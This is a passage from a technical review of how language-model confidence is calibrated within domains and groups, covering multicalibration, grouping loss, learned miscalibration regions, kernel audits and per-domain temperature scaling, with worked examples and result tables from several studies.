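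The revised algorithm beat linear scaling in all 16 topics, but by less than a point in these three. Nearly all the improvement came from an adjustment that ignores the topic. This suggests that, at the same confidence, the models made similar errors in different topics rather than opposite errors that would cancel in a pooled score. Some of the remaining 8 or 9 points may be sampling noise. Squared errors have no sign, so these results can't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident about law.

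### Features instead of lists of groups

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that companies rarely use multicalibration because someone has to define the groups, the algorithms are slow on large datasets, and the corrections can make predictions worse. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. A tree splits the data on conditions such as whether the user is over 40. MCGrad also gives the trees the model's current confidence as a feature, so a branch can pick out one cell of a group, such as users over 40 for whom the confidence is above 70%, without anyone having listed it. The trees reduce the average error in such cells to about zero. But this changes the confidences,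 so MCGrad fits another round of trees to the new ones. It stops when the error on held-out data rises, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

In tests on live traffic, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models at Meta. It also improved ECE for 86% of more than 120 other models. These are the company's own figures, and a better pooled ECE doesn't show that errors in particular groups became smaller. The tests didn't cover a chatbot's confidence in its answers, but the approach could still work for that, with features such as the topic, the wording and the age of the person concerned.

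### How much data the groups need

The number of answers in each cell limits what any of these methods can find. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its answers are spread evenly over ten confidence levels, each cell holds 0.1% of the data. Detecting a 5-point gap requires 256 answers per cell, so the benchmark would need 256,000 answers.

Adding more groups of the same size takes much less extra data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the amount of data sufficient for their algorithm grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With Bonferroni's correction, going from 57 tests to 10,000 raises the number of answers needed per cell to detect a 5-point gap only from about 710 to about 1,330.

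In their worst-case bounds, halving the tolerance multiplies the data needed by about 45 for multicalibration but only by 4 for multiaccuracy. In practice, less data may be enough. Still, an evaluator with a few thousand answers will probably learn more from measuring one signed gap for each combination of labels than from searching through every confidence level.

Computing time is a separate problem. If the algorithm checks each group, the time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Decision trees and other learning methods can search for miscalibrated groups without listing every group, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that no shortcut works for every class of groups, assuming that certain codes are hard to break.

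### Who chooses the groups

A model can be multicalibrated on one class of groups and not on another, so the result depends on which class is chosen. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out that the class can't include every possible group, because one of those groups would be the model's own wrong answers, and only a perfect model would pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by allowing only groups that someone could identify from the available information, without knowing the outcomes.

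That rule excludes impossible demands, but it also limits the check to the information available. If nobody records whether a medical question concerns a child, the 12-point errors in the example stay hidden. A company testing its own assistant could also leave out attributes on which the assistant does badly. Publishing the attributes and the minimum group size would let readers see what the company checked.

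Kobalczyk and van der Schaar object that errors may not follow any division people would think of, so they learn the regions from the errors themselves. MCGrad only partly addresses this objection, since someone still has to choose its features.

### Whether the extra correction is worth making

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset, they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors or Black women, and compared the calibration error in the worst group with and without multicalibration. According to their conference slides, the models without it could train on all the data, including the part that the others had to set aside for correction. This makes the comparison fair, because a developer also has to choose between using that data for training and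 using it for correction.

The correction often added little. Models that were calibrated from the start also tended to be fairly well calibrated in every group. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the multicalibration algorithms didn't improve the worst group's error. They were also sensitive to their settings and needed extensive tuning to avoid overfitting. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve to the confidences, sometimes did nearly as well without any settings to tune. Similarly, Guy and colleagues report that isotonic regression lowered their multicalibration score $M$ from 0.047 to 0.032 on American census data without using any groups.

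One possible theoretical explanation is that a flexible model trained to minimise its error should already have shifted its confidence on any simple group where doing so would lower that error. Hansen and colleagues caution that the proofs assume an idealised form of training.

The explanation is less convincing for the confidence a chat assistant states, because developers don't usually train assistants to minimise the error in those statements. Hansen and colleagues found that multicalibration can help models that start out poorly calibrated, as well as large image and language models. But their language models had at most 90 million parameters and classified online comments and product reviews, so the size of the benefit for a modern assistant is unknown. Their results give developers a reason to doubt that the correction will help, but developers still have to check the groups to find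 out whether any correction is needed.

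## Finding miscalibrated regions without domain labels

A multicalibration check can miss opposite errors if they cancel inside every group it covers. An evaluator can measure how much error might be hidden this way, then search for it by grouping questions according to their errors.

### What remapping confidence can't remove

Platt scaling and isotonic regression replace each confidence value with another, so answers that had the same confidence before still have the same confidence afterwards. Dey and colleagues use the three parts of the Brier score (miscalibration, grouping loss and the remaining uncertainty, or outcome noise) to show what such a correction can change. Grouping loss, which the confidence values hide, arises because answers with the same confidence can differ in $p$, their chance of being correct given what the evaluator knows.

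Replacing each confidence $c$ with $\tau(c)$ turns the miscalibration term $\overline{(c-a)^2}$ into a mapping error, $\overline{(\tau(c)-a)^2}$, where $a$ is the accuracy of all answers given at confidence $c$. The other two terms don't change, so even the best remapping, $\tau(c)=a$, doesn't reduce the grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the same for every proper score.

Developers often also require a remapping to preserve the order of answers, which can add a little more error. Suppose answers at 60% confidence are right 90% of the time, and equally many answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time. The ideal remapping would reverse their order, but the best order-preserving one gives both groups 80%, which adds 0.01 to the Brier score. Checking calibration would not reveal this added error, because the remapped confidences are perfectly calibrated.

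Dey and colleagues illustrate the miscalibration that pooled scores can hide with a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The model is overconfident by 80 points on the wrong answers and underconfident by 20 points on the rest. If it had given every answer 90% confidence instead, its Brier score would have been 0.17. Remapping 90% to 80% would remove the extra 0.01, but the wrong answers would still have the same confidence as the right ones.

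How much of the 0.16 counts as hidden depends on what the evaluator knows. Suppose 40% of the questions involve a length of time, and half of the answers to those are wrong:

| What the evaluator knows | Outcome noise | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the confidence | 0.16 | 0 |
| Whether the question involves a length of time | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Whether the answer confuses minutes with hours | 0 | 0.16 |

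Calculating the grouping loss therefore requires an estimate of $p$ from information beyond the confidences and marks. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest getting this estimate from a powerful reference model.

Dey and colleagues trained predictors of correctness for four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using the probabilities of the answer options and the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. On yes-or-no reading questions, reducing these predictors to an order-preserving function of confidence raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. If the predictors were exact, an answer's chance of being correct would typically differ by 11 to 13 percentage points from the best estimate such a function could give. On science exam questions, the increase was clear for only one model.

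### A signed gap for every question

A large grouping loss doesn't show which questions are responsible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore estimate a signed gap at each question $x$:

$$g(x) = c(x) - p(x)$$

They call this a miscalibration field and define it with the opposite sign, so in their paper negative values mean overconfidence. The field can differ between two questions with the same confidence, whereas a reliability diagram represents both with the same point.

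The difficulty is that each question supplies only one outcome. At 80% confidence, confidence minus outcome is −20 points for a right answer and +80 points for a wrong one, and neither figure reveals much about the gap at that question. The estimate has to average over similar questions:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i(x)\,(c_i - y_i)}{\sum_i K_i(x)}, \qquad K_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

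Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers that represents the question, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A question at the same position as $x$ gets a weight of 1, one at distance $\sigma$ gets 0.37 and one at distance $2\sigma$ gets 0.02. Smooth ECE also averages over neighbours, but its neighbours are answers with similar confidence.

The result depends on which questions count as similar. If questions about the same subject have opposite errors, averaging by subject cancels them again. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small neural network to produce $\phi(x)$ from the language model's hidden state. They train it to maximize the average of $\hat g(x)^2$. Suppose half the questions have a gap of +10 percentage points and half have a gap of −10. A representation that mixes the two halves gives estimates near zero, while one that separates them gives an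 average square of 0.01.

Without a safeguard, the network could greatly increase the average squared estimate by moving every question far from all the others. Each estimate would then be that question's own confidence minus its outcome. Even for a perfectly calibrated model at 80% confidence, the average square would be 0.16, sixteen times the value for the real errors in the example. To prevent this, training penalises the network for any question whose neighbours' weights, including its own, add up to less than 20.

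An average over twenty equally weighted answers at 80% confidence still has a standard error of 9 points, so the penalty alone doesn't make the estimates precise. The final estimates average over up to 20,000 training questions and never include the outcome of the question under test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use separate validation questions to choose $\sigma$ and the strength of the penalty. They pick the settings that lower the Brier score most when they correct each confidence by its estimated gap.

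### Recovering known errors

Artificial data can test the method because the true gaps are known. On the three clusters described earlier (one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated), the estimated gaps correlated at 0.95 with the true gaps on held-out points. The method had no access to the cluster labels.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also generated errors that rise and fall in waves. The method recovered these well unless they were both weak and rapidly alternating. A network trained to predict each answer's error directly, without averaging over neighbours, failed once the data contained four or more waves, even when it was larger and trained for longer. Choosing the settings without knowing the true gaps usually lowered the correlation only slightly, by a median of 0.008, but in the worst case, where the errors were weak, it lowered the correlation by 0.56.

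These tests are easier than real use. The artificial points had only two coordinates, and their errors were designed to depend on position. A language model's hidden state has a thousand or more coordinates, and the model's errors may depend less clearly on position.

### Regions in real models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to twelve open models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four datasets: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the medical multiple-choice questions of MedMCQA, and HH-RLHF, a collection of prompts, each with two candidate replies and a human's choice between them. This gave 48 combinations of dataset and model.

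In each combination, they defined an overconfident region, where the estimated gap was above +5 points, and an underconfident region, where it was below −5. They then measured smooth ECE on held-out questions in each region and subtracted the smooth ECE of the whole test set from the higher of the two. The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations. With cut-offs between 1 and 15 points instead of 5, 14 to 20 combinations reached 0.06.

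According to the paper's main text, the worst region in each of those 18 combinations contained 41% of the test questions on average. But the sizes in its table of individual results average about 26% for the same 18, ranging from 0.7% to 48.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Most of these regions are much too large to be rare edge cases, though the 41% average may be too high.

A large worst-region difference also doesn't mean that a model makes opposite errors. If a model is overconfident by 5 points overall and by 15 points in one region, the difference is 0.10 even if the model is never underconfident. Some of the estimated fields showed mostly overconfidence, while others had clear regions of both overconfidence and underconfidence.

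The regions differed between models that answered the same questions. On the medical questions, the worst-region difference was 0.064 to 0.084 for the three Llama models but at most 0.004 for every Qwen and Gemma model. A warning about one model's medical answers may therefore not apply to another's.

All twelve were base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their confidence covers a wider range, which makes errors easier to see. But results from base models can't be used to test the satisfaction-and-liability hypothesis, which concerns pressures that mostly act in later training. If opposite errors are already present in base models, though, later training can't be their only cause.

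The method also requires each answer to be marked either right or wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave open-ended answers to future work. In their multiple-choice tests, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave the letter it chose, not as confidence stated to the user.

The HH-RLHF results need particular care because this dataset supplied 7 of the 18 combinations and the paper's main illustration. For this dataset, "confidence" is the probability that the model gives to the first of the two replies, even when it prefers the second. Suppose the model gives the first reply 30%, but people choose it only 10% of the time. The method counts this as overconfidence. But the model gives the second reply 70%, and people choose it 90% of the time, so the model is underconfident in the reply it prefers.

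Under this convention, a single kind of error can even produce regions with opposite signs. A model that is always too sure of its preference might give the first reply 80% when the true chance is 60%, and 20% when the true chance is 40%. The method would report an overconfident region and an underconfident one. Because these errors occur at different confidence levels, pooled ECE would detect them too, so they can't explain a large worst-region difference on their own. But the signs of the HH-RLHF regions are weak evidence of whether a model is too sure of its judgments.

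### Could the search have found patterns in noise?

A flexible search over thousands of questions will find some region that looks bad by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this by shuffling the outcomes of the training and validation questions and repeating the whole procedure, including the training of the representation. They left the test outcomes alone, did this 20 times for each of six combinations, and compared the worst-region differences:

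| Dataset | Model | Real outcomes | Shuffled outcomes (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real difference was larger than with shuffled outcomes in all six combinations, usually by many standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain these regions. But Qwen3-8B had a difference of 0.063 with shuffled outcomes, above the 0.06 threshold used to count the 18 combinations, so passing that threshold is not enough to show that a region is real. The method had also already found moderate or strong variation in the six combinations, and at least 12 of the 18 were not checked this way.

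Shuffling also leaves a link between confidence and calibration error. If average accuracy is 60%, answers at 90% confidence are right about 60% of the time after shuffling, so they appear overconfident, while answers at 40% appear underconfident. The search can then divide questions by confidence, and one group may really be worse calibrated on the test set. This may explain why some of the shuffled differences are so large. Shuffling outcomes only among answers with similar confidence would better test for errors that confidence alone doesn't reveal.

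Bootstrapping the test questions gave intervals above zero for all 18 combinations, such as 0.113 to 0.136 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. However, the bootstrap kept the regions fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from searching for them. This weakness is clearest for Gemma-3-1B on MMLU-Pro, where the interval is 0.069 to 0.148 but the region contains only about eight test questions (0.7% of roughly 1,200). Even when the model's confidence is 80%, the signed gap on eight answers has a standard error of 14 points.

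Retraining the representation from different random starting points gave similar fields, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 in the same six combinations. Two runs agreed on the sign of the gap for 79% to 91% of questions. The overall pattern is therefore fairly stable, but on the other 9% to 21% of questions, the model counts as overconfident in one run and underconfident in the other.

### Testing whether errors follow chosen features

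An evaluator who only needs to know whether any pattern remains can run a test without mapping it. Dey and colleagues propose a kernel audit, which checks whether similar questions tend to have errors in the same direction. The evaluator fixes a measure of similarity $k$ in advance, takes $J$ new prompts, and computes each answer's residual $r_j$, its confidence minus its outcome. With one answer per prompt, the statistic is

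$$T = \frac{1}{J(J-1)} \sum_{j \ne l} r_j\, r_l\, k(x_j, x_l)$$

In the minutes-and-hours example, the residual is +0.8 for a confused answer and −0.2 for a correct one. Let the similarity be 1 if both answers are confused or both are correct, and 0 otherwise. Pairs of confused answers make up 4% of all pairs and have a residual product of 0.64, and pairs of correct answers make up 64% and have a residual product of 0.04. The expected value of $T$ is therefore 0.0256 + 0.0256 = 0.0512. If the similarity depended only on confidence, every pair would count equally, the mixed pairs would contribute −0.0512, and the expected value would be zero.

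If the model answers each prompt several times, the audit compares answers only across different prompts, because answers to the same prompt can share mistakes, which would produce positive products even for a calibrated model. To find how large $T$ can get by chance, the evaluator subtracts the average contribution from each prompt's contribution, multiplies each result by a separate random number, and recomputes $T$. Dey and colleagues repeated this 1,999 times per audit. When each prompt had eight answers that usually shared an outcome, the audit rejected a calibrated model in 5.0% of trials, the intended rate.

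They also simulated a model with two confidence levels and two equally common groups of questions. It was overconfident in one group and underconfident by the same amount in the other. The share of trials in which the audit detected an error depended heavily on the features used to measure similarity:

| Error in each group | Prompts | Confidence and group | Confidence only | Group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
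| 5 points | 100 | 13% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 points | 500 | 44% | 5% | 65% |
| 5 points | 2,000 | 98% | 6% | 99.8% |
| 10 points | 100 | 36% | 5% | 60% |
| 10 points | 500 | 97% | 5% | 99.8% |

The audit based on confidence alone never had a detection rate above its false-alarm rate, because the opposite errors cancelled at each confidence level. The audit based on group alone did best because it tested only for the kind of error that was present. When the simulated model instead distorted its confidence in the same way in both groups, the ranking reversed. With 500 prompts, the confidence audit detected the distortion in 68% of trials and the group audit detected it in 5%.

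A rejection means the errors are related to at least one of the chosen features. It doesn't identify the region, the direction of the error or its size in percentage points. An evaluator can look for the region by adding the residuals of all answers, each weighted by its similarity to a given question. This sum is the numerator of the kernel average in the miscalibration field, so a large positive value indicates overconfidence near that question. The evaluator would then have to measure the gap on new data.

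Failing to reject shows even less. If the similarity measure scores confused and correct answers as 90% alike, the expected $T$ in the minutes-and-hours example falls from 0.0512 to 0.005, even though the model's errors are the same. An audit with such a measure could easily miss an 80-point error. To show that the remaining errors are small, an evaluator needs an upper limit on them. Dey and colleagues derive a conservative upper limit on the quantity that $T$ estimates, but it also depends on the similarity measure.

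### Acting on a region that has no name

A user knows that a question is about law before asking it, so they can use the signed gap for legal questions to judge how far to trust the answer. A learned region has no such label, so a user can find out whether a question falls in it only by running the question through the language model and the trained representation. Dey and colleagues note that hosted models may return token probabilities but not hidden states, in which case customers couldn't do this.

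Subject labels may not describe the regions either. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar plotted the learned representation for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the overconfident and underconfident regions each contained a mix of subjects, although some clustering by subject remained. Splitting this benchmark by subject would therefore leave opposite errors within subjects. The plot covers only one model on exam questions and includes no casual conversation, so the division between casual and professional questions may still matter.

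Learned regions are more useful to software than to people. A program with access to the hidden state can adjust each answer's confidence or send answers from an overconfident region to a human reviewer, without needing a name for the region. But the developer has to repeat the search whenever the model changes. It would also be hard to explain to a doctor why one of two similar questions was sent for review and the other wasn't.

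Named domains are easier to explain, compare between models and write into a policy. They also take far less data to check. Estimating a signed gap takes a few hundred marked answers per domain, whereas Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had between about 12,000 and 193,000 examples per dataset.

An evaluator can sometimes identify what the answers in a learned region have in common. In one audit of real answers, Dey and colleagues found that the learned rule selected answers longer than 1,018 tokens. They compared it with a screen for answers of exactly 1,024 tokens, presumably the length at which the model was cut off. A developer can fix such a cutoff directly, and grouping the answers by subject would not have revealed it.

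To name a region, the evaluator reads questions from it, writes a rule that someone could apply before seeing the answer, and measures the signed gap on new questions that fit the rule. In the minutes-and-hours example, the rule might be "asks about a length of time". If the model is 80% confident on such questions but gets half of them wrong, the gap is +30 points. With 25 new questions, the standard error is 10 points, which is usually small enough to confirm a gap of that size. If the gap on the new questions is close to zero, either the rule doesn't describe the region or the region was noise.

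## One correction for all domains, or one for each

Developers often correct an overconfident model with temperature scaling, which applies the same adjustment to every answer. If the model is overconfident in only some domains, the adjustment can make it underconfident in the others. The new underconfidence then offsets the remaining overconfidence when the domains are pooled, so the pooled score can improve while calibration within the domains gets worse.

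### How one temperature spreads an error

For a question with $K$ options, the model computes a logit $z_i$ for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers usually choose the $T$ that minimises log loss on a set of labelled questions. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct option.

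Suppose a model answers questions with two options and is 90% confident every time. A quarter of the questions are casual, and it gets 80% of those right. The rest are medical, and it gets 90% right. Overall accuracy is 87.5%, so the best single temperature is about 1.13, which lowers confidence from 90% to 87.5%.

| Domain | Share of answers | Accuracy | Signed gap before | Signed gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
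| Casual | 25% | 80% | +10 points | +7.5 points |
| Medical | 75% | 90% | 0 | −2.5 points |
| All | 100% | 87.5% | +2.5 points | 0 |

Applying the same 2.5-point correction to both domains lowers pooled ECE from 0.025 to 0 but raises within-domain ECE from 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 to 0.25 × 0.075 + 0.75 × 0.025 = 0.0375. Within-domain ECE rises because the correction reduces the casual error by 2.5 points but gives the medical answers, which are three times as numerous, a 2.5-point error they didn't have before.

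More generally, if a share $w$ of the answers is overconfident by $g$, the rest are calibrated, and all have the same confidence, the correction changes within-domain ECE from $wg$ to $2w(1-w)g$. Within-domain ECE rises whenever fewer than half of the answers are overconfident.

The correction still lowers the Brier score slightly, from 0.1100 to 0.1094, because squaring gives the large error on casual questions more weight than the small error on medical ones. But someone who asks only medical questions gets worse confidence values than before.

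### Four domains, one temperature

Yan and Guo found this effect in their smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. They fitted a temperature of 1.108 on 1,993 labelled validation questions. They then applied it to the probabilities they had already stored for the test questions, so that only the temperature changed.

| Domain | Scored questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
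| General | 96,922 | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 200,000 | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 4,300 | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Financial | 3,600 | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| Pooled | 304,822 | 1.07% | 0.28% |

Within-domain ECE, the average of the domain values weighted by number of questions, was 1.17% before the correction and 1.37% after it. Before the correction, pooled ECE was only slightly lower than within-domain ECE, so little error was cancelling between domains. After it, pooled ECE was about a fifth of within-domain ECE, so most of the cancellation in this model came from the correction.

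The model was initially overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and calibrated on average on medical ones. The temperature reduced the overconfidence on general questions to 1.4 points and left medical answers underconfident by 1.1 points and financial answers by 2.0. Weighted by their shares of the questions, the general gap adds about +0.4 points to the overall gap and the medical gap about −0.7, so they largely offset each other.

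Chance can't explain the medical change. The temperature doesn't affect accuracy, so the whole change in the gap comes from lower confidence. The 200,000 questions are also enough to measure accuracy to within about 0.2 points. The financial gap is less certain because Yan and Guo's 95% intervals for accuracy extend 1.3 to 2.0 points on either side in the legal and financial domains, so a calibrated model could show a gap close to −2.0 by chance.

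Law doesn't fit a simple division between general and professional questions. Lowering the model's confidence reduced its ECE on law questions, which suggests that it was overconfident about law and probably still was after the correction. The satisfaction-and-liability hypothesis predicts underconfidence about law instead. The amount of training data doesn't explain why law and finance differed, because the model trained on 24,000 questions from each.

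Yan and Guo ran the same comparison on five other models. Three of the six only choose among options, while the other three, which they call unified, can also pick out names and other phrases in a text. Weighting their domain results by the number of questions gives:

| Model | Temperature | Pooled ECE before / after | Within-domain ECE before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.108 | 1.07% / 0.28% | 1.17% / 1.37% |
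| 2B | 1.075 | 1.49% / 0.64% | 1.51% / 0.84% |
| 4B | 1.025 | 1.26% / 0.98% | 1.30% / 1.10% |
| Unified 0.8B | 1.133 | 1.12% / 0.43% | 1.19% / 1.05% |
| Unified 2B | 1.062 | 0.92% / 0.26% | 1.02% / 0.91% |
| Unified 4B | 1.099 | 0.97% / 0.14% | 1.06% / 1.13% |

Pooled ECE fell in all six models, but within-domain ECE rose in two and fell by less than pooled ECE in the other four. After correction, the unified 4B model has the lowest pooled ECE of the six but the second-highest within-domain ECE. Its medical ECE rose from 0.16% to 0.90%.

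These are small effects in small models, and Yan and Guo trained each model only once. Merging the fine-tuned weights into the base model, a routine step before release, could matter just as much. In the 4B model, the temperature lowered legal ECE from 1.65% to 1.33%, but merging then raised it to 2.02%. The results are better evidence of how a global correction can go wrong than of how much damage it usually does. Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each domain when the domain is known at the time of the question, but they leave testing this to future work.

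### When groups need opposite corrections

Khan and Misri tested a separate temperature for each question format on Laya. They grouped questions by format rather than subject, but the statistical problem is the same. Laya already applies built-in temperatures, so a fitted value of 1 means its published probabilities need no change. They computed the corrected ECEs by cross-fitting, which means they fitted each temperature on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth.

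| Type of question | Questions | Signed gap | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | −5.4 points | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| 11 or more options | 270 | +22.5 points | 4.20 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Rating | 89 | +8.3 points | 1.03 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | −11.7 points | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.068 |

The two largest groups need opposite corrections. A single temperature for all the questions came out at 2.43, which is too low for the questions with many options and far too high for those with three to five. Applying it raised macro-ECE from 0.143 to 0.210 and pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

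Although it was fitted to the data, the correction more than doubled the pooled error, probably because the fit minimises log loss, not ECE. Log loss penalises confident mistakes very heavily. A wrong answer adds a loss of 6.9 if the correct option was given a probability of 0.1%, but only 1.6 if it was given 20%. On questions with many options, Laya's median confidence was 99.9%, yet 28% of its answers were wrong. Lowering the confidence of every answer avoids some very large penalties on those questions, but it makes answers to the 681 questions with few options much more underconfident.

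A developer who checked only pooled ECE would have rejected the single temperature for Laya but accepted the one for Yan and Guo's smallest model, although within-domain ECE rose in both cases.

With separate temperatures, Laya's pooled ECE fell to 0.039 and its macro-ECE to 0.073. About 60% of the fall in macro-ECE came from the questions with many options. Another 30% came from just 25 yes-or-no questions, whose original error was within the chance floor. The largest group hardly improved, probably because it contains opposite errors, such as those on Japanese and Arabic questions, and a single temperature can't correct both.

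Random splits also make the result look better than it would on new data. Khan and Misri drew their questions from seven test sets. When they fitted the temperatures on six sets and tested them on the seventh, macro-ECE fell only to 0.099. ECE rose on two of the seven, from 0.058 to 0.092 on the multilingual set and from 0.143 to 0.156 on a set where Laya had to rate urgency. They also tried 32 other versions of Laya and related models. Separate temperatures lowered macro-ECE for 31 of the 33 models on random splits, but for only 21 when a whole set was held out.

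Even the held-out sets were similar to the others, because the same language model wrote and labelled all the questions. It labelled each question a second time without access to its first label, and Khan and Misri dropped the questions whose two labels differed. A different language model agreed with the remaining labels 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the set. This suggests the labels are reliable, but real customers may write differently from a language model.

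### How many labels a separate correction needs

A temperature is a single number, so fitting it takes little data. With ten labelled questions per group, separate temperatures lowered Laya's macro-ECE to 0.089, and with up to 320 they lowered it to 0.078. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, did better than a temperature once each group had about 40 questions, and reached 0.046 with up to 320.

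Ten questions can be enough to reduce a large error but not to show that the reduction is real, so a developer still needs a larger test set for each domain. Temperatures fitted to small groups are also unstable. For the 25 yes-or-no questions, the 95% interval for the temperature ran from 0.20 to 0.88, or from extreme sharpening to a slight adjustment.

The fitted temperature can also depend on how the probabilities were stored. Khan and Misri's records round them to four decimals, so many unlikely options become zero, and the fit has to replace those zeros with a small positive number. Depending on that number, the temperature for questions with many options was 4.20, 2.84 or 2.25. Macro-ECE was nearly the same with all three, so each was a useful correction, but none is a precise estimate of how far Laya's original logits were off. Storing the logits avoids this rounding problem.

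### Recognising the domain from a few questions

Separate corrections normally require labelled answers from every domain. In 2024, Li and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement with a model that predicts the correction needed from a few unlabelled questions.

Li and colleagues started from an example on MMLU in which overconfidence in some subjects offset underconfidence in others. The language model they tested had an ECE of 0.02 on five subjects combined, but a higher ECE on each subject separately, including about 0.07 on virology. Sampling noise probably accounts for part of the difference. They acknowledge that the small samples make the MMLU curves jagged, but say they found the same pattern on XNLI, where the samples are larger. XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and covers ten genres in each of 15 languages.

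The recalibrator, a separate fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, reads 20 questions without their answers and predicts a precision curve, which gives the accuracy of all answers above each confidence level. Two points on the curve, together with the number of answers above each level, give the accuracy of the answers in between. Suppose 80% of the 100 answers with confidence above 70% are right, and 90% of the 60 answers with confidence above 80% are right. Then 80 − 54 = 26 of the 40 answers in between are right, or 65%, so the recalibrator can replace confidences between 70% and 80% with 65%.

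To train the recalibrator, Li and colleagues built 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled domains, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They calculated the true precision curve for each mixture and taught the recalibrator to predict that curve from 20 of the mixture's questions. The method still needs many labelled answers for training, but none from the mixture it later corrects. It could therefore choose a correction for a user from their first few questions.

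They tested it on 2,000 new mixtures per benchmark and compared it with a single temperature fitted on all domains together:

| Model and benchmark | ECE without correction | One temperature | Recalibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| PaLM 2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.045 |

The single temperature made little or no difference to PaLM 2-Large, while the recalibrator lowered ECE in all three tests. Fitting a temperature on the 20 questions with their correct answers did worse than no correction, giving an ECE of 0.079 for PaLM 2-Large on MMLU. Twenty labels are too few to estimate accuracy well at each confidence level, but the questions alone can give a good idea of the subject. Using the true precision curve for each mixture would have reduced ECE further, to between 0.009 and 0.016.

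Li and colleagues also used the predicted curves to choose a confidence cut-off above which at least 90% of answers should be right. For PaLM 2-Large on MMLU, they counted how often each method met that target and measured recall, the share of correct answers that the cut-off let through:

| Source of the cut-off | Mixtures that met the target | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all questions | 64% | 0.88 |
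| Average of the domains' curves | 78% | 0.84 |
| 20 labelled questions from the mixture | 47% | 0.86 |
| Recalibrator | 85% | 0.80 |

Part of the recalibrator's advantage here comes from its training, which penalised predictions that were too high five times as much as predictions that were too low, and so pushed the cut-offs up. With equal penalties, it met the target for only 68% of mixtures, barely more than the single curve. The lower ECEs are better evidence that it recognised the subjects, because unequal penalties alone probably wouldn't reduce calibration error.

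The recalibrator also worked on ten XNLI domains left out of its training, meeting the 90% target for 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for the single curve. But an XNLI domain is a combination of genre and language, so the recalibrator had probably seen the same genres in other languages, and a new subject could be harder. The method also handles only multiple-choice questions, and Li and colleagues left models trained for chat to future work.

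### When confidence decides whether to answer

Many systems answer only when the model's confidence is above a cut-off and pass other questions to a person. Suppose casual and medical questions are equally common, and the earlier model gives every answer 80% confidence but is right on 70% of casual questions and 90% of medical ones. Because every answer has the same confidence, the system must answer either every question, with 20% wrong, or none. If the developer allows at most 15% of the answers to be wrong, it can answer none. Correcting confidence by domain lets the system answer the medical questions, which are half of the total, with 10% wrong, and pass on the casual ones.

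Khan and Misri measured this cost on Laya. They set each cut-off to keep wrong answers at or below 10% on the questions used for fitting, then applied it to other questions:

| Scheme | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, published confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off, after a temperature for each group | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A cut-off for each group, published confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

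The single cut-off on the published confidence had to be extremely high because the overconfident answers to questions with many options were concentrated at the top of the scale. Almost no answers from the other groups passed it, so nearly all that did were to questions with many options, and 13% of those were wrong.

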